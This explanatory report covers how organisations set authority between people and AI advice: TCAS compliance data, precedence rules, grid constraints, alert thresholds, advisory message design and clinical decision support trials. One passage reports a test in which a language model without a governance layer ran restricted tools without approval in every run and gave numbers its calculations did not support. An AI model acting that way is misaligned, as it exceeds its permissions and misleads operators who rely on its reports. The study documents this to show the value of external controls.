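A clear rule does not guarantee that people will follow it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used radar data from about nine million flight hours over core European airspace. They found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess 1,032 of them. Under Method A, their first measure, pilots had followed only 38% of these advisories after eight seconds and were flying in the opposite direction in 34%.

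The second figure does not mean that a third of pilots did what the Tupolev's crew did. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory requires, and ignores what the aircraft was doing beforehand. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned height when TCAS issues a level-off advisory, and the pilot has halved the rate of climb after eight seconds, the aircraft is still going up, so Method A can count this as an opposite response. Level-off advisories account for 315 of the 348 opposite responses.

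An eight-second deadline is also slightly too short. ICAO's standard pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates at a quarter of gravity, taking another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute from level flight. A perfect response therefore takes 8.1 seconds.

Method B allows for reaction time and acceleration, and classifies a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

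| Measure | Advisories | Followed | Weak or no response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 4% |
| Method A, 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Method A, 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Method B, 8 seconds | 894 | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| Method B, 12 seconds | 803 | 54% | 34% | 1% | 11% |

The published totals cover different numbers of advisories, but this does not explain the gap between the methods. The study also breaks down the Method B results by whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. Those figures add up to 1,029 advisories, and the shares are still 55% followed and 1% opposite.

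The improvement after 12 seconds under Method A is partly real and partly a result of measuring late responses too early. The sample also changes, because advisories that ended sooner drop out. Method B shows no improvement. Even under Method A, there was little improvement for the kinds of advisory given at Überlingen. Pilots had followed 22% of "climb" advisories after 8 seconds and 21% after 12, while the share for "descend" rose from 25% to 31%.

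Method B better measures whether pilots obey, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) recommends it to airlines. By that measure, pilots rarely disobey outright but often respond weakly or not at all. Neither method isolates the situation at Überlingen, because the study did not examine why pilots failed to comply or whether a controller had told them to do something else.

In practice, pilots may still put controllers' clearances ahead of TCAS advisories. TCAS often gives a level-off advisory to an aircraft that is approaching its assigned height quickly, even though the controller has separated the traffic correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots delay levelling off until they reach that height. The wording of the advisory may once have added to the problem. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes how the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed,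 adjust" confused pilots and led some to respond in the wrong direction, before "Level off, level off" replaced it.

Pilots report better compliance than the radar study found. In a survey of 3,800 pilots summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said they had not followed 15% of advisories and had responded in the opposite direction to 6%. Their main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. But the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

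Lack of practice may be part of the explanation. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, report one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. A precedence rule for rare emergencies has to work for people who have never used it outside training.

Newer publications add little on compliance. IATA's *SIRM Insights* discusses airline data from April 2022 to March 2024, but few airlines had contributed. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, reports that advisories have become more frequent since 2022, which is a separate matter from whether pilots comply with them. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary revised in March 2025, still gives the radar study's figures.

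### Four precedence rules

SERA.11014 gives the machine's instruction priority over the person's. An organisation could also give the person's instruction priority, follow the more cautious instruction, or send the conflict to a third party. Each rule needs different conditions to work.

| Rule | Time | Information | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wins | Enough to compare the instructions and act | The reasons for the advice, and relevant facts the machine lacks | The person's judgement must be better in the cases where the two disagree |
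| The machine wins within a narrow range | Can be seconds | Sensors that cover everything relevant within the range | High and tested, with an exception for obvious danger and a procedure for faults |
| The more cautious instruction wins | Little, once there is an agreed order of caution | A ranking of the options from safest to most dangerous | Either party may be wrong fairly often, if stopping costs little |
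| A third party decides | Enough to reach and brief someone, hear the answer and act | Both instructions and the reasons for them | A working connection and an independent view |

**The person wins.** This rule suits most advice in the invented control room, where the operator has ten minutes to decide and may know about a repair crew that the AI has no record of. The AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether she should win, because the AI could be right more often overall and still be wrong in nearly every case involving a crew, and those may be the cases when she overrides it.

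**The machine's advisory should take priority within a narrow range of situations.** Pilots should follow TCAS over a controller partly because seconds matter and partly because its advisory may be coordinated with one given to the other aircraft. The second reason applies less often than the Überlingen collision suggests, since only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of the encounters in the radar study. The rule also needs to rank warnings from different machines. The Tupolev's manual, for example, gave ground-collision warnings priority over TCAS.

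Even a reliable machine depends on the person who carries out its instructions. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) identifies a major weakness of TCAS in its assumption that every pilot will wait five seconds and then fly the manoeuvre precisely. Airbus has partly removed that dependence with the A380 and A350, which can fly the manoeuvre automatically, according to 50 Sky Shades.

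Staff also need to know what to do if they think the machine is faulty. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites a simulator study in which crews who suspected a malfunction tended to limit TCAS to traffic warnings or put it on standby. That may be sensible for one crew, but it removes the protection the rule depends on.

**The more cautious instruction takes precedence.** This rule works better where stopping is clearly safer than continuing, as when the field engineer blocks switching because a crew is at risk. It would not have helped at Überlingen, where neither climbing nor descending was safer in itself, because each was safe only if the other aircraft did something different.

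Letting either the operator or the AI stop a switching operation causes more false alarms. Suppose each misses 5% of dangerous operations and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the rule lets through only 0.25% of dangerous operations but blocks almost 10% of safe ones. If both rely on the same out-of-date limit for line A, their errors are no longer independent and much of the protection disappears.

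**A third party decides.** Before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert on his own display. The FAA recounts that he tried three times in the last 48 seconds to telephone Zurich, but the line was dead. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the regulations required him to coordinate with the responsible controller first. A third party therefore needs a tested connection and permission to act if that connection fails. In the control room, the supervisor can settle a disagreement about whether to wait if the operator reaches him while there is still time to switch or buy generation.

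An organisation can combine these rules, as long as no conflict falls under two of them. For line A, the field engineer's safety stop could override everyone, the supervisor could settle disagreements between people, and the operator could settle her own disagreements with the AI.

### How far the TCAS rule applies to other AI

Much of the protocol would work for other kinds of AI advice. Any organisation can put the same rule in every manual, have staff practise it and require an acknowledgement before responsibility returns. Giving the machine's instructions priority in a conflict is much harder to transfer.

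TCAS answers one narrow question by applying fixed rules to measured distances and altitudes, and it has to meet a certified standard. It can give only a few answers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) lists nine kinds of main advisory for ACAS X, a newer system of the same type, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". Crews can practise each one, and engineers can search simulated encounters for failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that TCAS still began to produce too many alerts as airspace grew busier, and that its complex rules make it difficult to adapt.

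A language model can give an unlimited range of answers, and small changes in the wording of a request can change its answer. The company could make it choose from the three options for line A, but limiting the options does not establish how often the model chooses correctly. Some researchers assess AI agents as they would trainee controllers. This may show that an agent is competent in the scenarios tested, but not that it has the fixed behaviour that lets a pilot follow TCAS without checking.

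The operator has ten minutes to respond to the warning about line A, so even a very reliable AI does not need to overrule her. If line B had already failed and only seconds remained, the company might want a machine to overrule her. It should then give that power to a separately tested function with a short list of permitted actions, even if a language model still writes the advice on her screen.

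## Turning an AI's objective into an organisation's rules and thresholds

A precedence rule determines whether the operator follows the AI, but the AI's objective may still differ from what the company wants. Engineers usually build a model to minimise a loss, a number measuring how bad its errors are, or to rank options by a score. The company has duties, prohibitions, budgets and procedures, many of which are hard to express as a single number.

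Suppose line B has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in the next hour, and the resulting power cut would cost 20 million euros. Waiting then has an expected cost of 2,000 euros, while shifting generation costs 9,000 euros, so a model that minimises expected cost would recommend waiting. But the rule that a network must survive the loss of any one component applies however unlikely that loss is. The company could therefore break the rule by waiting, even though the model's arithmetic is correct.

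### Hard limits, costs and decisions for people

A designer can turn a norm into a hard limit, which removes an option, or into a penalty, which makes the option less attractive. Other norms have to be left for a person to apply.

To choose between a limit and a cost, the designer can ask whether the company would accept a breach in return for a large enough benefit. The company would never switch at a substation if that endangered a repair crew, so crew safety is a hard limit. If the designer instead entered the danger as a penalty of 50,000 euros, the AI would recommend switching whenever doing so saved more than that. The company does accept some wear on the switches every day in return for other benefits, so wear can be entered as a cost.

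A person should remain responsible for applying a norm when the system lacks the facts to apply it, or when someone will have to justify the trade-off to the people who bear the risk.

| Norm in the invented control room | Form |
|---|---|
| Never switch where a crew is at risk | Hard limit |
| Keep the network able to survive one failure | Hard limit, with the exceptions the law allows |
| Avoid wear on equipment and payments to generators | Cost |
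| Decide whether saving 9,000 euros justifies a small risk of a local power cut | Shift supervisor |

Some rules set an order of preference. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) explains that German law requires grid operators to prioritise network measures, such as switching, over paid changes in generation. Because switching is cheap, a model that minimises cost will usually follow this order, but its plan might include a small payment instead of a long series of switching operations. A system could follow the order strictly by first looking for a plan without payments. But searching in stages can miss effective switching actions, so Donkiewicz and colleagues optimise both together. A company that does the same should check the resulting plan against the legal order.

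Hard limits can also conflict, leaving no permitted option. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, expect a system to respect hard constraints even when its goals conflict or its information is incomplete. In practice, the AI should then report the problem and list the conflicting limits, so that a person with the authority to relax one of them can take over.

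Many of an organisation's norms are not written down. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected such norms by showing European grid operators possible network layouts and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints, such as creating no new congestion, keeping voltages safe and coordinating with neighbouring grids. Other organisations could copy this simple method, although it only uncovers objections to the options people are shown.

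The answers will also differ between companies. In *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), one of two grid operators required a check that switching would not worsen the effects of losing a busbar, a conductor that connects several lines inside a substation. The other operator's grid was assessed without considering busbar failures, so a supplier cannot give both operators the same set of limits.

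### The rule that a grid must survive one failure

Engineers call this rule N-1, meaning all N components minus one. The EU's rules for transmission grids, published on EUR-Lex, require the remaining components to stay within their security limits after the loss. Each transmission operator lists the failures to consider and simulates them at least every 15 minutes.

The rule allows some flexibility. A line can often carry too much current for a short time without damage, and the EU rules allow such temporary overloads if the operator has prepared a response that it can complete in time. An operator also need not comply with N-1 during a switching sequence, while preparing and activating a response, or, unless the member state decides otherwise, when the consequences would be purely local.

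If the invented company is a transmission operator, these details decide which of the AI's three options it may use.

Whether the operator may wait depends on how long line A can carry 104%. Suppose it can carry 110% for 20 minutes. She may then wait, provided that switching at the substation would bring the flow back under 100% within 20 minutes of line B failing. If nobody can switch because a crew is working there, she may wait only for as long as it takes to arrange another response. The AI should therefore offer waiting as an option only alongside the response that makes it safe.

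Switching may solve the problem with line B but create another. In the new layout, losing line C might overload line D, so the AI has to simulate the whole list of failures again. The EU rules also require operators to consider the risk that switching will cause a fault.

Buying 60 MW helps only if it takes enough power off line A. If the line's limit is 500 MW, 104% is 520 MW, so the purchase has to take at least 20 MW off the line. Power spreads over many routes, so moving 60 MW of generation relieves any one line by less than 60 MW. Under the EU rules, the action should be the most effective and economically efficient one, activated as close to real time as possible, which counts against buying an hour of relief too early.

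Because of the exception for local consequences, the EU rules might allow the company to save the 9,000 euros and accept the risk if the power cut could not spread beyond its own area. A designer who programmed N-1 as an absolute limit would have hidden this choice from the supervisor. Leaving N-1 out would have been worse, because the model would accept the risk whenever the expected cost was low enough.

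### GridOptions

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses a tool called GridOptions that leaves some of these trade-offs to its operators. The first version, described in *GridOptions Tool* by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, covers nine substations in a part of the 110 kV grid where new solar parks have strained capacity. Operators can reroute power by opening or closing couplers, the switches that join busbars.

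The tool plans the next day in five steps:

1. It calculates the load on every line for each permitted layout and each hour, using a fast approximation.
2. It discards layouts that exceed the security limits and favours those that would stay usable for longest.
3. It builds many plans for the day, each with a different random weighting of the objectives.
4. It groups similar plans and picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
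5. It checks these with the more exact software that TenneT already uses in operations.

There are five objectives to minimise: the load in normal operation, the load after a single failure, the number of times the layout changes, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching at each change. There are also hard limits, such as a maximum of three open couplers. The load on the lines is both a limit and an objective, because an overload is unacceptable and, below that point, a larger margin is better.

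These objectives conflict, since the plan with the lowest load may need a lot of switching. If the tool produced a single best plan, someone would have to decide in advance how much switching a 5% reduction in load was worth. If it produces several, the operator can make that judgement after seeing them.

She does so the evening before. A table shows the load, the substations to switch and the open couplers for each hour of each plan, with warnings in yellow and red. She can look up individual failures and switches, and she may have information that was not available when the tool ran. Operators prefer to keep every coupler closed when feasible, and they carry out all the switching themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* argues that giving people evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, compared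 with advice they can only accept or reject. It also notes that GridOptions still lacks estimates of uncertainty.

A plan that staff understand can be worth more to a company than a slightly better one they don't understand. TenneT's first deployment gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans instead of the newest plans every day, because new plans took too long to calculate and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The team planned to update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after discussing new plans with operators.

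Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. This does not show that operators make better decisions with the tool. German operators approved all seven plans that Donkiewicz and colleagues discussed with them, but the researchers had chosen those seven, so this is not a success rate.

A list of options can also omit the best one. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, looked for every plan that no alternative beats, where beating a plan means being at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, their exact method took under three minutes once the loads had been calculated. It found plans that the evolutionary search they tested had missed and that removed the calculated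 overloads with little switching. They caution that a load below 100% in the fast approximation does not guarantee safe voltages or stability, so an operator choosing between plans needs to know which limits the system has checked.

### Checks outside the model

A language model may ignore a hard limit that appears only in its instructions. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, put the limits in separate software. Their prototype works with a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model fed with measurements. The operator asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model chooses from nine analysis tools and fills in the settings. A governance layer then applies four rules:

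- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- Each request has a maximum number of steps, normally five.
- Tools with side effects need the operator's approval. Each approval covers one tool with particular settings, works once and normally expires after five minutes.
- Every number in the results comes from the calculation software. The model refers to a result by a label, and the layer fills in the value, unit and time.

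The researchers ran 118 test tasks three times with the layer and three times without it, using the same model. The tasks included malformed requests and deliberate attacks.

| Measure | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tool for an ordinary analysis task | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Completed an ordinary analysis task | 92.5% | 47.3% |
| Ran a restricted tool without approval | 0 of 45 runs | 45 of 45 runs |
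| Gave only numbers that the calculations supported | 100% of answers | 39.2% of answers |

The model chose tools about equally well in both conditions, so the layer accounts for the difference in rule-breaking. In the main test of 590 runs, the system completed 93.7% of tasks and never broke a rule. It also broke no rules in 1,416 runs with four different models. That result is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 0.2%, and it applies only to tasks like those in the test. With one person using the system, the checks added about 12 milliseconds to requests that took about two seconds.

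These results are strong evidence that software can enforce simple rules on a language model, but the rules covered fairly harmless actions. The restricted tools ran a simulation of line failures and two kinds of forecast, and none operated real equipment. The test software also stood in for the operator and approved the proposals. In three of 60 runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request had named two. The layer correctly held these proposals for approval, but only an attentive person would have noticed the missing line.

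The layer also cannot detect when a number fails to answer the operator's question. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the model chose the wrong data or settings, for example by retrieving solar generation instead of wind. The figures were genuine and correctly labelled, but misleading to anyone who did not read the label. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators catch such errors.

In the invented control room, a similar layer could block switching while a crew is at the substation and reject any layout that fails the N-1 simulation, but it could not decide whether a local risk is worth 9,000 euros.

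### Deriving an alert threshold

Many AI systems produce a probability instead of a plan, and the organisation has to decide how high that probability must be before staff receive an alert. This threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm, C_FP, and the cost of missing a real case, C_FN.

If a case has probability p of being real, raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the alert is wasted if the case is not real. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. An alert is worthwhile when silence would cost at least as much:

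p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally harmful, so an organisation that keeps 50% as a default is assuming that they are, perhaps without anyone having considered it.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

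- The probabilities are calibrated, so that about 10% of the cases scored at 10% are real.
- Each type of error costs the same in every case, and both costs are on one scale.
- Correct decisions cost nothing, or the two costs already allow for what they cost.
- Staff recognise a real case when they review it.
- Staff have time to review every alert.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the formula to security alerts. They used a public dataset of labelled network traffic and two standard detection models, and assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Simulated analysts followed one of three rules.

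| Rule for escalating an alert | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated probability of at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

Compared with the 50% rule, the lowest threshold cut the total weighted cost by 83% for the first model and 93% for the second. Some of this reduction was to be expected, because the researchers judged the rules by the same ten-to-one ratio they had used to set the threshold. They also changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A further safeguard of escalating uncertain cases between 45% and 55% had no effect, because those cases were already far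 above the 9.1% threshold.

The study illustrates how much a threshold can change the outcome even when the detection model stays the same. It provides no evidence about real analysts, who would have faced about 57% more false alarms with the first model and about 50% more with the second than under the 50% rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 40 people.

### When staff cannot review every alert

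Many security teams already receive more alerts than they can handle, so it is often wrong to assume that staff have time for every one. Suppose a security team has 2,000 cases a day, of which 20 are real threats, and can review 60. It can choose between two settings. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

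| Setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Real cases among them | Real cases without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 10% | 216 | 18 | 2 |
| Strict | 70% | 2% | About 54 | 14 | 6 |

The broad setting flags more real cases, but the team can review only 60 of its 216 alerts. If staff take them in order of arrival, they will reach about five of the 18 real cases on an average day. Under the strict setting, they can review every alert and reach all 14 real cases it flags. They could also keep the broad setting and review the 60 alerts with the highest scores, but this amounts to raising the threshold.

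With enough staff to review 216 alerts a day, the team could catch four more real cases daily than under the strict setting. It would also have to review about 158 more false alarms, or roughly 40 for each extra real case. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the extra reviews would not be worthwhile even if reviewers were available. If a miss costs 100 times as much, they would be, and the team would miss those four cases only because it is too small.

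They then result from a staffing decision, which a named manager must own. The manager can pay for 3.6 times the present reviewing capacity or accept about 1,460 extra missed cases a year. This decision needs its own row in the authority map, because otherwise the analysts on shift may get the blame for cases that never appeared on their screens.

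## Writing the advisory message

Once a case passes the threshold, the AI system has to present it to an operator. The message may be the only part of the translation layer she sees, and she reads it while watching a live network. If she cannot tell from the message who should decide or how long the advice is valid, even a good authority map will not help her much.

### Eight fields

An advisory message needs eight pieces of information. Each helps prevent contested authority (two people think the decision is theirs), vacant authority (nobody thinks it is theirs) or nominal authority (the person formally responsible for the decision cannot really make it).

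| Field | Content | Ambiguity it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The role that must decide, and who else has the message | Vacant and contested |
| Proposed action | What to do, and where | Vacant, because an alarm without a proposal can look like news that needs no decision |
| Standing | Information, advice or instruction | Contested, and nominal if staff mistake advice for an order |
| Grounds | The measurements, limits and calculations behind the advice, and their age | Nominal |
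| Uncertainty | How far the figures could be wrong, and what the system has no data on | Nominal |
| Alternatives | The other options, including waiting, and who may approve each | Nominal, and contested if the approvers differ |
| Expiry time | When the advice stops being valid | Contested, because two people may act on different versions |
| If nobody responds | What happens next, and who takes over | Vacant |

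A message's standing is easy to get wrong because its name may not match its force. A TCAS "resolution advisory", for example, is an instruction. A designer should therefore define the three levels once and use the same words on every screen. Information needs no decision, advice needs a decision but leaves it open, and an instruction requires action unless a stated exception applies.

The last field matters because the network stays unchanged whether an operator has decided to wait or has not seen the message. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* describes a timer in the company's security software that limits how long someone has to approve an action before the request escalates. Administrators set the limit in minutes for each severity level. If every escalation runs out, Splunk notifies any executives the administrators have named. Notifying them does not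 settle whether to take the action, so the message should also explain what the system will do until someone decides.

### The message about line A

In the invented control room, the operator might receive this message at 14:10.

| Field | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| To | Desk operator. Copy to shift supervisor |
| Proposed action | Switch at the substation, so that line A stays within its limit if line B fails. You may order this |
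| Standing | Advice. The network stays as it is until you act |
| Grounds | Every line is within its limit now. If line B fails, line A will carry 520 MW, or 104% of its limit. After switching, it would carry 460 MW. The new layout passes the simulation of every listed failure. Flows measured at 14:09, limit checked on 2 November |
| Uncertainty | The flows could be 10 MW higher or lower. The crew schedule is 40 minutes old, so call the field engineer before switching |
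| Alternatives | Shift 60 MW of generation for an hour. This costs 9,000 euros, cuts the 520 MW to 490 MW and needs the supervisor's approval. Or wait until 14:20, if the substation is clear. Line A can carry 110% for 20 minutes, and switching takes five |
| Expires | 14:20, or earlier if the flow on line A changes by more than 10 MW |
| If nobody responds | The supervisor's phone rings at 14:13. The AI takes no action |

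A poor version might appear on every screen in the room, above two buttons marked "Confirm" and "Dismiss":

> WARNING: Line A 104%. Recommended action: switch at substation. Confidence 91%.

The message appears to describe an overload that is already happening, which could push the operator into switching too quickly. It isn't addressed to anyone, so she and the supervisor may both respond, or each may leave it to the other. The 91% could be the chance of an overload, the chance that switching would fix it, or just a score from the model. In any case, it does not account for the repair crew.

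Pressing "Dismiss" could mean that she has decided to wait, disagrees or wants to clear her screen. If line B then fails, an inquiry will find a record of the click, but it won't show why she clicked. The message also has no expiry time, so someone could still press "Confirm" at 15:00, after a crew has arrived at the substation.

The full message takes about a minute to read, which is acceptable when the operator has ten minutes but not when she has ninety seconds. A designer can show the action, the standing, the expiry time and the call to the field engineer first, and put most of the rest one click away. The call has to stay on the first screen because skipping it could kill someone.

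### A legal specification of advice

US law specifies in unusual detail what counts as advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Excluded software is exempt from the rules for devices, which can include clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

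The agency's presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or medical sensors, or patterns in those signals.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
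3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria limit what goes into the software. The third limits who the message can address and how much authority it can have, because software is a device if it advises patients directly or is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgement. The fourth covers the grounds for the advice and its uncertainty.

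The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs the software needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), including an example of a program that fails the criterion. The program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But doctors cannot see which information it took from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The large training set may make the program more accurate, but it does not help a doctor check the advice for one patient.

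The FDA also warns against information overload. It wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available, as the two-level message for line A does.

**Single recommendations.** Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one answer instead of a list was a device. The law firm Covington notes that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. Since January 2026, the FDA has said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

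Legally, such a program still fails the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA can therefore withdraw its leniency later. Covington adds that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

The change makes sense for message design, because a list padded with options that nobody should choose gives the reader no real choice. But showing a single option next to a "Confirm" button can leave the reader with authority in name only. A designer can avoid both problems by showing the one suitable option alongside the main options the system rejected and why it rejected them.

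The 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The FDA has moved this exclusion to the fourth, and on 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete a leftover reference. It reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for similar software that predicts future risk more generally. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the line between these two kinds of prediction is unclear.

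An alarm classified as a device can still be used, but its safety has to come from testing and oversight beforehand, because the recipient cannot be expected to check it. The same reasoning applies to TCAS.

The FDA's test depends mainly on what the developer intends and discloses, whereas the EU's highest court, ruling on credit scores, looked at how heavily lenders relied on them. Software could therefore meet all four FDA criteria even if a doctor accepted every recommendation without reading the reasons. Meeting the criteria is evidence that the message is well designed, but not that doctors read it carefully.

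The guidance mentions AI only as one example of a method. Covington notes that it leaves open how AI products could meet the criteria, which is a particular problem for language models because their makers may be unable to describe the basis for an individual answer. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include drafting guidance on generative AI.

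### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the officers' work for errors during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool.

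In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves on. These fields cover the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

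| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing |

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, but a blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult cited the two abnormal values, noted that the diagnosis did not cover them, and suggested investigating causes "such as iron deficiency or chronic disease". The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. That may well have been right, but the list of completed tests had not changed, so the clinician had turned a possible cause into a diagnosis without a new test result. A separate field for uncertainty might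 have made the difference between a possible cause and a diagnosis clearer.

Timing mattered as much as wording. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. Small details of the interface also affected use. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and produce a series of pop-ups. After the launch, so many clinicians used the tool at once that it slowed down, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

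Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, justified a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, though, the tool gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required too large a change in how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

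The better tool made little difference until Penda helped clinicians use it. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool and tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown. During the first month, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

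### Fewer errors but similar outcomes

Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits from this rollout. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

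*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later, larger test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

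| Result | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the share of patients seen by officers with the tool varied by clinic. At one clinic, officers without the tool saw 585 patients and officers with it saw 90. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish an effect.

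But a panel of Kenyan family physicians again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, their records had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes.

These results are compatible because few errors lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Judging from the 2025 figures, about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. If every failure came from a diagnostic error and the tool prevented 16% of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%.

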